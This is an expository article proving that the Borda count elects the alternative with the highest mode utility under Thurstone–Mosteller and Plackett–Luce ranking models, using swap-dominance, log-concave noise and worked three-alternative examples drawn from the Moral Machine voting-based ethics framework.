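# Does Borda count pick the best alternative? Swap-dominance efficiency under Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models

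## What the guarantee says, with a three-option example

Preference learning fits a statistical model to people's past choices in order to predict their future ones. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which someone looks at two options and picks the better one. A few dozen comparisons give a rough idea of what a person cares about, enough to work out how they would probably rank options they haven't seen. Making a decision also requires a voting rule, a procedure that turns rankings into a winner. Voting rules belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

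The Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is one of the oldest of these rules. It gives an option one point for every other option that a voter ranks below it. When the rankings come from a learned model, the model already contains an estimate of how good each option is, so we can check whether Borda, which uses only the rankings, elects the option with the highest estimate. Under two of the standard models, Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce, Borda always elects that option.

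The proof came out of a project on self-driving cars. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine might settle ethical dilemmas by aggregating ordinary people's judgments, since ethicists have not agreed on the principles. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors see a car whose brakes have failed and choose between two outcomes, each of which sacrifices somebody. A session has 13 such dilemmas. Each outcome is a list of features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and how many victims belong to each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The dataset held 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. A real accident could easily involve a set of outcomes that no visitor had compared,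 perhaps more than two, and the car would have a split second to choose.

### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

Social choice theorists call the options alternatives. A denotes the set of alternatives and m their number. A ranking lists every alternative from most to least preferred, so abc means a first, b second and c last. There are m! possible rankings, which is six for three alternatives, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten.

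A profile, π, is a distribution over these rankings. For each ranking σ, π(σ) is the share of voters who hold σ or, equivalently, the probability that a randomly drawn voter holds it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022), which restates and extends the 2017 framework, calls this an anonymous profile because it records shares but not names.

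The probability reading also applies to a single voter. Suppose a researcher has estimated her preferences from 14 answers but is still unsure how she would rank a, b and c. Then π(σ) is the probability that σ is her ranking. So one person whose ranking is uncertain can have the same profile as a large crowd whose members disagree, and a voting rule will return the same winner for both.

A voting rule takes a profile and returns the winning alternative, or several if they tie. Ties are unavoidable because a rule that favours no voter and no alternative cannot separate two alternatives in symmetric positions in the profile. Plurality, the most familiar rule, picks the alternative with the highest total probability of being ranked first. The Borda count gives m − 1 points to the top alternative in a ranking, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. An alternative's Borda score is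 its average number of points over the profile, weighting each ranking by its probability.

### How noisy utilities turn into rankings

A random utility model generates the ranking probabilities. It assumes that each alternative x has a fixed central value μ, called the mode utility because it is the peak of x's utility distribution. Each time a voter ranks the alternatives, she perceives each one's central value plus some random noise, and sorts them from the highest perceived value to the lowest. Because the noise varies, two alternatives with similar central values might change places from one ranking to the next. If this is repeated indefinitely, the frequencies of the possible rankings (six for three alternatives) converge to the probabilities that make up a profile.

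The two models differ only in the shape of the noise. In the Thurstone–Mosteller (TM) model, the perceived utilities are independent Gaussian variables (bell curves) with different centres and the same variance, which Noothigattu and colleagues fix at 1/2. In the Plackett–Luce (PL) model, they are independent Gumbel variables with different centres and the same scale γ. A Gumbel curve has a longer tail on the right, so its mean lies about 0.577γ above its mode, or peak. This shift is the same for every alternative, so ordering alternatives by mode or by mean gives the same result.

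Gumbel noise looks like an odd choice until one sees what it buys. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, set out two equivalent descriptions of the PL model. One is the noisy sorting just described. The other involves no noise variables at all. Give each alternative a strength, e^(μ/γ), and build the ranking from the top down. The first place goes to alternative x with probability

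P(x first) = e^(μx/γ) / (sum of e^(μy/γ) over all y in A).

Then remove the winner and fill the second place by the same formula from the alternatives that remain, and carry on until only one is left. (Alipour and Goyal write β for 1/γ, the inverse noise level: a high β means that rankings follow the utilities closely.)

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents the model in this second way, as a chain of independent choices, and links it to Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. If a is one and a half times as likely as b to come first among three alternatives, it is also one and a half times as likely to come first among thirty.

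Both models also have a weaker property called consistency, which a system needs if it will face many different sets of options. A model is consistent if removing an alternative from every ranking of the full set A, then adding the probabilities of rankings that become identical, gives the distribution that the model assigns to the smaller set directly. Models with independent random utilities are consistent because the perceived values of a and b are the same whether or not c is present. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) gives the PL version, which is that a PL model restricted to any subset is again a PL model with the same parameters. Conversely, any consistent family of ranking distributions can be described in terms of random utilities, though the utilities need not be independent or share one noise distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues adapt this converse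 from older work.

### A Plackett–Luce example with strengths 3, 2 and 1

Suppose alternatives a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1. With γ = 1, their mode utilities are the natural logarithms of these strengths, about 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Alternative a ranks first with probability 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 1/2. If a is first, b ranks second with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, so the ranking abc has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probabilities of the other five rankings follow in the same way.

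| Ranking | Calculation | Probability | Points for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| acb | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 2, 0, 1 |
| bac | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 1, 2, 0 |
| bca | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 0, 2, 1 |
| cab | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 1, 0, 2 |
| cba | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 0, 1, 2 |

These six numbers are the profile. For Borda, a collects two points from the rankings that begin with it and one point from those where it comes second:

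- a: 2 × (1/3 + 1/6) + 1 × (1/4 + 1/10) = 1.35
- b: 2 × (1/4 + 1/12) + 1 × (1/3 + 1/15) = 1.067
- c: 2 × (1/10 + 1/15) + 1 × (1/6 + 1/12) = 0.583

The scores add up to 3 because every ranking is worth 2 + 1 + 0 points in total. Alternative a wins, and it also has the highest mode utility.

Pairwise probabilities give the same scores more quickly. An alternative earns one Borda point for each alternative below it, so its average score is the sum of its probabilities of ranking above each rival. In the table, a ranks above b in abc, acb and cab, whose probabilities add up to 3/5. It ranks above c in abc, acb and bac, whose probabilities add up to 3/4. Its average score is therefore 3/5 + 3/4 = 1.35. The average score is 2/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.067 for b and 1/4 + 1/3 ≈ 0.583 for c.

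This identity holds for every profile, with no assumption about noise, and Alipour and Goyal define the Borda score by it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the corresponding average, so an alternative's Borda score is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. When the rival is equally likely to be either of the other two alternatives, the score is 0.675 for a, 0.533 for b and 0.292 for c.

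What the PL model adds is an easy formula for the terms of the sum. The probability that x ranks above y is the strength of x divided by the combined strength of the two, so 3/(3 + 2) for a against b. Nothing about c enters into it. This is consistency at work, since striking c out of the six rankings leaves ab with a probability of 3/5, exactly what the model gives when a and b are the only alternatives. In terms of utilities the pairwise probability is a logistic function of the difference,

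P(x above y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μx − μy)/γ)),

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model.

The pairwise terms also make it fairly clear why a had to finish ahead of b. Alternative a beats c 75% of the time, while b beats c only 67% of the time. When a and b are compared directly, a wins 60% of the time and b wins 40%. Both of a's terms are larger than the corresponding terms for b, so a's total must be higher. With more alternatives, a would also do better than b against each additional rival, because the logistic function rises with the difference in utility.

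More noise narrows the margin without changing the order. Doubling γ to 2 turns the strengths into their square roots, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, and the Borda scores become 1.184, 1.035 and 0.780. The lead of a over b falls from 0.283 to 0.149. A smaller lead makes it more likely that a limited sample of ballots drawn from the model will put the wrong alternative on top, but the guarantee concerns the exact probabilities, where any lead is enough.

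### The same exercise with Gaussian noise

The TM model has no top-down recipe. The probability of a single ranking is an integral over m Gaussian variables, and the whole profile would take m! of them. For the Borda score, though, pairs are enough, and pairs are simple. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. Since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the perceived difference between x and y has mean μx − μy and variance 1, and therefore

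P(x above y) = Φ(μx − μy),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. The convenient variance of 1 is what the choice of 1/2 achieves.

Suppose a, b and c have mode utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Then a beats b with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.691 and c with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, so its Borda score is 1.533. Alternative b beats a with probability 0.309 and c with probability 0.691, so it scores 1.000. Alternative c beats a with probability 0.159 and b with probability 0.309, so it scores 0.467. These scores are sums of the unrounded probabilities, and they again rank the alternatives in the order of their mode utilities.

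Unlike PL, TM does not obey Luce's axiom, so removing an option can change the odds of coming first between the others. With all three options available, a comes first with probability 0.630 and b with probability 0.272, odds of about 2.32 to 1. Without c, the probabilities are 0.691 and 0.309, and the odds fall slightly to 2.24 to 1. TM is consistent, so removing c leaves the probability that a ranks above b at 0.691, but consistency constrains the distribution over whole rankings and does not fix the odds of coming first. The Borda result does not require those odds to stay fixed, and it holds under both models.

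### What the theorem covers

For any finite set of alternatives, applying the Borda count to the profile implied by a single TM or PL model selects exactly the alternatives with the highest mode utility.

The word "exactly" in the guarantee covers ties. If the strengths in the PL example were 3, 3 and 1, a and b would both score 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and c would score 0.5. Borda would elect both a and b, as it should, because they have equal strength in the model.

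Noothigattu and colleagues reached the result through swap-dominance, a very demanding sense in which one alternative can be better placed than another across a whole profile, rather than by adding up pairwise probabilities. They wanted a statement about voting rules in general, and this approach also covers rules that do not reduce to pairs. Within a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model, the choice of Borda matters less than it may seem, because plurality and every other rule that awards points by position picks the same winner, unless it gives every position the same points. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) proves this for Plackett–Luce, showing that the order of the scores follows the order of the strengths whatever points the positions carry.

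For Borda alone, the PL half is much older. It follows from an identity that links an alternative's average win rate to the logistic formula above. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo, with later rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Ford. Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, independently confirmed the Gaussian half. He studied people who pick one favourite from a menu, and defined an item's generalised Borda score as the probability that it wins on a random menu of a given size that includes it. With menus of two, this is the average pairwise win rate, which equals the ordinary Borda score divided by m − 1. He proved that with normal or Gumbel noise, identically distributed across items, these scores rank all the items in the same order as their underlying utilities. His result assumes that no two items have equal utilities,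 so it doesn't cover the ties that the 2017 theorem handles.

In this theorem, the "best" alternative is the one with the highest mode utility in a single shared model. If that model misrepresents what people want, Borda will elect the wrong alternative, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons per person may be too few for truly accurate models of individuals. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a population in which each voter has a different model, because there is no single list of mode utilities. A natural meaning of "best" is then the highest average utility, which is a different quantity, and Borda may or may not elect the alternative that maximizes it. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the 1.3 million voters' models into one before any decision arose and applied the theorem to that model.

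This setting now extends beyond trolley problems to language models. Developers routinely ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a scoring function to the replies. Halpern and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model, the pairwise form of PL, as widely used for this step.

The theorem reduces the computation needed to find the Borda winner. Applying a voting rule directly to ten alternatives requires a profile of more than 3.6 million ranking probabilities, and under TM even one of these is hard to compute. The pairwise identity reduces this to 45 probabilities for Borda, one for each pair, and the theorem reduces it further to ten mode utilities. In the Moral Machine system, each alternative is a vector x of 23 feature values (the features described above plus the total number of characters), and its mode utility is μ = w·x, where w is the vector of learned weights. The car's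 computer would calculate μ for each of the ten alternatives and choose the one with the largest value, which a full Borda count over the model's profile would also elect.

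## Checking that the noise model makes the better option dominate

The Borda scores in the example put a ahead of b on average, over the whole profile. Swap-dominance is a stricter comparison because it has to hold for every ranking separately. Take any ranking with a above b, exchange the two, and leave every other alternative in its place. Alternative a swap-dominates b if, whichever ranking one starts from, the original has at least as much probability as the exchanged version. In symbols,

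π(σ) ≥ π(σ′) for every ranking σ with a above b,

where σ′ is σ with a and b exchanged.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that an alternative with higher mode utility swap-dominates one with lower mode utility under TM and PL. They show separately that Borda respects swap-dominance. The first result doesn't involve a voting rule, so one can check it before computing any Borda scores.

### The three swap pairs in the 3:2:1 example

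With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, there are three pairs of rankings to compare for a and b, one for each position of c.

| Place of c | Ranking with a above b | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | abc, 1/3 | bac, 1/4 | 4/3 |
| Middle | acb, 1/6 | bca, 1/12 | 2 |
| First | cab, 1/10 | cba, 1/15 | 3/2 |

The ranking with a above b is more likely in all three rows, so a swap-dominates b. By the same check, a swap-dominates c (1/3 against 1/15, 1/6 against 1/10, 1/4 against 1/12) and b swap-dominates c (1/3 against 1/6, 1/4 against 1/10, 1/12 against 1/15).

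For PL, we can show this without calculus. The top-down recipe makes the probability of a ranking a product of fractions, which Marden (2017) writes out in full in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*. Every ranking uses each strength once as a numerator, so the numerators always multiply to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Only the denominators, which are the combined strengths of the alternatives still in the pool, can differ. For abc they are 6, 3 and 1, giving 6/18 = 1/3. For bac they are 6, 4 and 1, giving 6/24 = 1/4. Placing the stronger alternative earlier leaves less strength in the pool, which makes the denominator smaller and the probability larger.

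This works for any number of alternatives. Suppose a ranking has a in place i and b further down in place j. Exchanging them changes only the denominators for places i + 1 to j, where a is now among the remaining alternatives instead of b. Each of these denominators grows by the strength of a minus the strength of b, so if a is at least as strong as b, the exchange can't raise the ranking's probability.

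TM has no such product, but numerical integration of the earlier Gaussian example, with mode utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, gives the same pattern. The probabilities are 0.419 for abc and 0.211 for bac, 0.211 for acb and 0.061 for bca, and 0.061 for cab and 0.036 for cba. A proof that covers both models therefore has to start from the noise distribution.

Swap-dominance is a much stronger condition than winning a majority. Marden gives a profile in which 55% of rankings are abc and the other 45% are cba. Alternative a beats b by 55 to 45, but a does not swap-dominate b, because cba has a weight of 45% and cab, the same ranking with a and b swapped, has none. Fioravanti and colleagues point out that an alternative that swap-dominates another also wins at least half of their direct comparisons. It also has at least as good a chance of finishing in the top k places, for every k.

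### From mode utilities to densities

Let p_a(u) be the probability density of a's perceived utility at the value u, and let p_b(u) be the same for b. Pick two values u1 and u2, with u1 at least as large as u2, and suppose that a voter perceives one of the two alternatives at u1 and the other at u2. If a really is the better alternative, the higher value should be more likely to belong to a. The density inequality makes this precise:

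p_a(u1) · p_b(u2) ≥ p_a(u2) · p_b(u1) whenever u1 ≥ u2.

The left side is the density when a has the higher value, and the right side is the density when b does. Noothigattu and colleagues state the condition for the joint density of all the alternatives' utilities. With independent noise, the joint density is a product, so the factors for c and any other alternatives appear on both sides and cancel.

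Under TM and PL, the inequality holds exactly when μa ≥ μb (their Lemma 4.10). Their proof rearranges exponents, but it is quicker to take the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, which must be zero or more for the inequality to hold. This log ratio also measures how strongly the pair of values favours a.

Start with TM. A Gaussian density with centre μ and variance 1/2 is proportional to e^(−(u − μ)²), so the log ratio is

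−(u1 − μa)² − (u2 − μb)² + (u2 − μa)² + (u1 − μb)².

When one multiplies out the squares, u1², u2², μa² and μb² each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them disappear. The cross terms remain:

2u1μa + 2u2μb − 2u2μa − 2u1μb = 2(μa − μb)(u1 − u2).

If μa ≥ μb, neither bracket is negative, so their product is not negative. It is strictly positive when μa > μb and u1 > u2. In the Gaussian example, μa − μb is 0.5, so for perceived values of 1.2 and 0.4 the log ratio is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The values are therefore about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as likely to be 1.2 for a and 0.4 for b as the other way round.

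For PL, the Gumbel density with mode μ and scale γ is

(1/γ) exp(−(u − μ)/γ − e^(−(u − μ)/γ)).

The simple terms −(u − μ)/γ add up to (μa + μb − u1 − u2)/γ on both sides of the inequality, so they cancel, as does 1/γ². Only the inner exponentials are left. Each splits into a part that depends on μ and a part that depends on u, since e^(−(u − μ)/γ) = e^(μ/γ) · e^(−u/γ), and the log ratio factorises as

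(e^(μa/γ) − e^(μb/γ)) · (e^(−u2/γ) − e^(−u1/γ)).

The first bracket is the difference between the two strengths. The second is non-negative because e^(−u/γ) falls as u rises. So the log ratio is again non-negative when μa ≥ μb, and it is strictly positive when μa > μb and u1 > u2.

With strengths of 3 and 2 and γ = 1, the first bracket is 1. Perceived values of 1.2 and 0.4 then give a log ratio of 0.670 − 0.301 = 0.369, or odds of about 1.45 to 1 that the higher value belongs to a. Raising both values by 4, to 5.2 and 4.4, cuts the odds to about 1.007 to 1. Under PL, unlike TM, the odds depend on the level of the perceived values as well as the gap between them, so a pair of very high values gives almost no information about which alternative is better. The proof still holds because it relies only on the fact that the odds never fall below even.

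If μa < μb, both log ratios are negative whenever u1 > u2, and the inequality fails.

### From densities to rankings

The ranking abc occurs whenever a's perceived utility exceeds b's and b's exceeds c's, so its probability is the integral of the joint density over the region of all such utility triples. Lemma 4.9 extends the density inequality from single points to these regions.

It helps to separate the perceived values from the alternatives that receive them. Let t1 > t2 > … > tm be the m perceived utilities in descending order. A ranking σ then assigns t1 to its top alternative, t2 to the next one, and so on. If a is in place i and b is further down in place j, a receives ti and b receives tj. In the exchanged ranking σ′, b receives ti and a receives tj, while every other alternative keeps its value. (Ties between values have probability zero because the noise is continuous.)

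Both π(σ) and π(σ′) are integrals over the same set of descending lists. For each list, the integrand for π(σ) contains p_a(ti) · p_b(tj), the integrand for π(σ′) contains p_a(tj) · p_b(ti), and the remaining factors are identical. Since ti > tj, the density inequality makes the first integrand at least as large as the second, so π(σ) ≥ π(σ′). If μa > μb, the inequality is strict for every list, and π(σ) > π(σ′).

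In the Gaussian example, the list 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 gives abc when a has 1.2, b has 0.4 and c has −0.3. Swapping the values of a and b gives bac. The list contributes 2.2 times as much density to abc as to bac. This ratio is larger for lists with a wider gap between the top two values and smaller for lists with a narrower gap. Integrated over all lists, abc has probability 0.419 and bac has 0.211, so abc is about twice as likely.

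The argument holds for any number of other alternatives, however good they are, so if μa ≥ μb, a swap-dominates b in every finite set that contains both. Noothigattu and colleagues define swap-dominance for a whole model this way.

### A complete and transitive order

Swap-dominance needs two properties to identify a best alternative. For any two alternatives, at least one must dominate the other, and if a dominates b and b dominates c, then a must dominate c. If swap-dominance has both properties under a model, the model is called swap-dominance-compatible. Two alternatives may dominate each other, in which case they are tied.

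Profiles in general have neither property. With 55% abc and 45% cba, a does not swap-dominate b, and b does not swap-dominate a either, because abc outweighs bac. Transitivity can fail as well. Give abc, bac and cab a probability of one third each:

- Alternative a swap-dominates b, since abc ties with bac, cab outweighs cba, and acb and bca both have probability zero.
- Alternative b swap-dominates c, since bac ties with cab, abc outweighs acb, and bca and cba both have probability zero.
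- Alternative a does not swap-dominate c, since cab has probability one third and acb has probability zero.

TM and PL avoid both problems because each alternative has a single mode utility, and numbers have a complete and transitive order. It is enough to show that a swap-dominates b if and only if μa ≥ μb. The density inequality and the integration prove the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, suppose that a swap-dominates b. In the set {a, b}, the ranking ab must then be at least as likely as ba, so its probability is at least 1/2. This probability is Φ(μa − μb) under TM and the logistic function of (μa − μb)/γ under PL. Each is at least 1/2 only when μa ≥ μb.

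Noothigattu and colleagues write that Lemmas 4.9 and 4.10 directly imply a complete and transitive order, but the lemmas directly imply only completeness. Proving transitivity also requires comparing a and b on their own, because Lemma 4.9 only establishes the implication from densities to rankings. It doesn't by itself rule out that an alternative with a lower mode utility swap-dominates a better one. The omission is small and doesn't affect the conclusion.

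Alternatives with equal mode utilities dominate each other because exchanging them never changes the probability, so the definition needs ≥. Fioravanti and colleagues describe the relation in words as "at least as much weight" but print a strict > in the formula, which would make two equally good alternatives incomparable.

Lemma 4.18 of the 2017 work also shows that, in any consistent and swap-dominance-compatible model, removing alternatives neither creates nor destroys a dominance relation among those that remain. This can fail for other kinds of dominance. Fioravanti and colleagues give the example of two voters, one with the ranking abc and the other with bca. Both a and b have one first place, but b is in the top two for both voters and a for only one, so b has the better set of positions. If c is removed, the rankings become ab and ba, and b no longer has better positions than a.

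Each stage of the proof relies on different assumptions about the model.

| Stage | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mode utilities to densities | The higher value is at least as likely to belong to a | Independent noise with the same shape and scale for every alternative, and a shape that satisfies the density inequality |
| Densities to rankings | π(σ) ≥ π(σ′) | The density inequality, in its joint form |
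| Rankings to an order | Swap-dominance is complete and transitive | One mode utility per alternative, shared by all the rankings in the profile |

The TM calculation relies on the common scale because the terms in u1² and u2² cancel only when both Gaussians have the same variance. The proof needs slightly less than independence. For instance, a voter's mood might raise or lower every perceived utility by the same random amount, which would make the utilities correlated but leave every ranking unchanged.

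### Log-concave noise

The Gaussian and Gumbel calculations look quite different, but a single property of the noise explains both. Write f for the density of the noise, so that p_a(u) = f(u − μa) and p_b(u) = f(u − μb), and let g be the logarithm of f. After taking logs, the density inequality reads

g(u1 − μa) + g(u2 − μb) ≥ g(u2 − μa) + g(u1 − μb).

Now write s for u2 − μa, h for the gap u1 − u2 and d for the gap μa − μb. Both gaps are non-negative, and the inequality becomes

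g(s + h) + g(s + d) ≥ g(s) + g(s + h + d).

The right side uses the two outer points, s and s + h + d, and the left side uses two points between them with the same sum, s + h and s + d. Suppose g is concave, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the graph never dips below the straight line joining them. The point s + h is a fraction h/(h + d) of the way from s to s + h + d, and s + d is a fraction d/(h + d) of the way. These fractions add up to 1, so on the line joining the graph's two outer points, the heights at s + h and s + d add up to g(s) + g(s + h + d). The graph of g is on or above that line at both inner points, which gives the inequality.

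The converse also holds. If the inequality holds for all centres with μa ≥ μb, then setting d = h gives 2g(s + h) ≥ g(s) + g(s + 2h). The value of g halfway between any two points is therefore at least the average of its values at those points, which makes g concave when the density is continuous. So for noise added to a centre, the density inequality holds for all centres exactly when the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave.

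Statisticians usually state the same condition as a ratio. Dividing the density inequality by the two values of p_b shows that p_a(u)/p_b(u) never decreases as u rises, which is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Higher perceived values are therefore relatively more typical of the alternative with the higher centre. Saumard and Wellner (2014) list the property's equivalence with log-concavity as a basic fact in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (Zou, 2025) states the property in the cross-multiplied form used here, which also covers densities that are zero in places. In economics, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the same inequality to define likelihood-ratio dominance between distributions.

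To check a smooth density, take the second derivative of its logarithm and see whether it is ever positive. For the Gaussian with variance 1/2, log f is −u² plus a constant, so the second derivative is −2 everywhere. For the Gumbel, log f is −u/γ − e^(−u/γ) plus a constant, and the second derivative is

−(1/γ²) · e^(−u/γ),

which is negative for every u. Both densities are log-concave.

The second derivative also determines the size of the advantage. The log ratio from the density calculation is the integral of −g″(s + x + y), with x running from 0 to h and y from 0 to d. For the Gaussian, −g″ is always 2, so the integral is 2hd, which matches the TM formula. For the Gumbel, the integral is the product of the two brackets found earlier. The Gumbel's −g″ shrinks towards zero at high values, so the odds are nearly even at 5.2 and 4.4. Saumard and Wellner call a density strongly log-concave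 if, roughly, −g″ stays above some positive constant. The Gaussian is strongly log-concave and the Gumbel is not, but ordinary log-concavity is enough for swap-dominance.

This proof requires log-concave noise, but individual profiles can show swap-dominance without it. With two alternatives, any noise distribution works if both alternatives share it and their noise is independent. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so the alternative with the higher centre comes first at least half the time. Log-concavity is needed for the argument to work at every point, for any centres and any number of alternatives, and noise with tails much heavier than exponential isn't log-concave.

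### Earlier versions of the result

Statisticians had proved most of this long before 2017, under other names. Marden's notes, originally prepared around 1993, describe a property of ranking models called complete consensus. Suppose we know the exact places of all the alternatives except a and b, so that only the order of those two is undecided. The model has complete consensus if, for every such pair and whatever places the others occupy, the better alternative is still more likely to be ahead.

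If the positions of all the other alternatives are fixed, only the two rankings σ and σ′ remain. So, apart from the treatment of ties, complete consensus means that each alternative swap-dominates every alternative below it in the order. In the 3:2:1 example, a is ahead of b with probability 4/7 if c is last, 2/3 if c is in the middle and 3/5 if c is first.

Marden reports that noisy-utility models with independent noise have complete consensus when the noise has a monotone likelihood ratio, a result he credits to Henery's 1981 work. He lists PL as a separate case, citing Henery and a 1991 article by Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci. In his notation a smaller value is better, as with finishing times in a race, so his likelihood ratio decreases where the one above increases. Racing was the original setting, and *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races* (Henery, 2008), a chapter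 in a collection on racetrack betting, treats Plackett's model and a normal model as special cases of models that put the possible results of a race in a stochastic order.

The most likely ranking therefore lists the alternatives in order of mode utility. Any other ranking can be turned into this one by repeatedly exchanging two alternatives that are in the wrong order, and no such exchange lowers the probability. In the 3:2:1 example, cba has probability 1/15. Exchanging b and c gives bca, with probability 1/12. Exchanging a and b then gives acb, with probability 1/6, and exchanging b and c again gives abc, with probability 1/3.

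A more general version appears in *Functions Decreasing in Transposition and Their Applications in Ranking Problems* (1977). A function of two lists, which here would be the alternatives' centres and their perceived utilities, is decreasing in transposition if it meets two conditions. Reordering both lists in the same way leaves it unchanged, and swapping two entries of one list that are in the same order as the corresponding entries of the other never increases it. The joint density under TM or PL has this property by the density inequality. The article shows that integral transformations preserve the property, and Lemma 4.9 uses the same kind of integration argument.

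Noothigattu and colleagues combined the property with a condition on voting rules so that they could determine the winner of an election from a fact about ranking probabilities.

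## Getting from dominance to the Borda winner

An alternative's Borda score is an average over rankings, so the difference between two alternatives' scores can be written as a sum over rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues' proof consists almost entirely of grouping the terms of that sum into the same swap pairs that define dominance.

Write σ(a) for the place of a in the ranking σ, with 1 at the top. The ranking gives a m − σ(a) points and b m − σ(b) points, so if a is above b, a gets σ(b) − σ(a) more points than b. In the exchanged ranking σ′ the two have traded places, and b gets that many more points than a. Weighting each ranking by its probability, the pair adds

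(σ(b) − σ(a)) · (π(σ) − π(σ′))

to a's lead. Every ranking belongs to exactly one such pair, so adding this up over all the rankings with a above b gives a's full lead over b.

The first bracket is always at least 1. If a swap-dominates b, the second bracket is never negative, so a's score is at least as high as b's. If b does not also swap-dominate a, then π(σ) > π(σ′) for at least one pair. That pair adds a positive amount and no pair adds a negative one, so a's score is strictly higher and Borda does not elect b.

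In the example with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the three pairs for a and b contribute as follows.

| Pair | σ(b) − σ(a) | π(σ) − π(σ′) | Contribution to a's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc and bac | 1 | 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 | 0.083 |
| acb and bca | 2 | 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 | 0.167 |
| cab and cba | 1 | 1/10 − 1/15 = 1/30 | 0.033 |

The contributions add up to 0.283, which is the gap between the Borda scores of 1.35 and 1.067. More than half of this gap comes from the pair acb and bca. The probabilities of these two rankings differ by no more than those of abc and bac, but a and b are two places apart instead of one, so the difference counts double. In the Gaussian example, the same three pairs contribute 0.208, 0.300 and 0.025, which add up to 0.533, again the gap between the two Borda scores.

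The formula for the lead holds for every profile, and dominance only fixes the signs of its terms. Fioravanti and colleagues give a profile, taken from earlier work, where the signs are mixed: abc has weight 4/11, bac 2/11, bca 3/11 and cab 2/11. A majority of 6/11 prefers a to b, and the same share prefers a to c. The pairs abc/bac and cab/cba each add 2/11 to a's lead over b. But acb has no weight and bca has 3/11, so that pair subtracts 2 × 3/11 = 6/11, which puts b ahead of a by 2/11, and Borda elects b.

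Swap-dominance is sufficient for a Borda lead but not necessary, since an alternative can still lead when the pairs have mixed signs. In the earlier profile with 55% abc and 45% cba, the pairs contribute 0.55, 0 and −0.45 to the difference between a's and b's Borda scores, so a leads by 0.10.

### Strong swap-dominance efficiency

Noothigattu and colleagues turn what Borda does here into a condition that any voting rule might meet. A rule is strongly swap-dominance-efficient if, in every profile where a swap-dominates b,

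- the rule does not elect b, when b does not swap-dominate a;
- the rule elects both or neither, when b also swap-dominates a.

(The weaker condition, without "strongly", lets a rule elect b as long as it elects a too, and plurality meets only that one.)

The pairing argument already covers one-sided dominance. If a and b dominate each other, then π(σ) ≥ π(σ′) and π(σ′) ≥ π(σ) for every pair, so the two probabilities are equal. Every term in a's lead over b is then zero, so they have the same score, and Borda elects both or neither.

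Noothigattu and colleagues use symmetry instead of scores for this step. Each ranking has the same weight as the ranking with a and b exchanged, so exchanging the two names throughout the profile changes neither the profile nor the list of winners. But Borda is neutral, meaning it treats all alternatives alike, so exchanging the names must also exchange a and b in the list of winners. Since the list stays the same, it must contain both of them or neither. This argument works for every neutral rule.

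Fioravanti and colleagues define a matching condition for majority comparisons, where a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. No rule meets this condition on every profile, because majorities can form a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the condition can forbid a rule from electing any alternative. Cycles can't occur under one-sided swap-dominance, because the dominating alternative always has a higher Borda score than the one it dominates.

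The strong condition alone, though, may not determine the winner. If 55% of the rankings are abc and 45% are cba, a swap-dominates c, so Borda can't elect c. But neither a nor b swap-dominates the other, so one has to compute their scores, 1.10 and 1.00, to see that a wins. Under a swap-dominance-compatible model, any two alternatives are comparable, so this problem never arises.

### The winners under a compatible model

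By Lemma 4.19 of the 2017 work, if a model is consistent and swap-dominance-compatible, a strongly swap-dominance-efficient rule elects exactly those alternatives that swap-dominate every other available alternative.

Because the order is complete and transitive and the set is finite, at least one alternative dominates all the others. Let a be any such alternative, and suppose the rule does not elect it. The rule must then elect some other alternative b, which a dominates. If the dominance is one-sided, the rule can't elect b under the strong condition. If it is mutual, the rule can't elect b without also electing a. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the rule elects a.

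Now take an alternative x that fails to dominate some y. Because the order is complete, y dominates x. The dominance is one-sided, so the rule does not elect x. The winners are therefore exactly the alternatives at the top of the dominance order.

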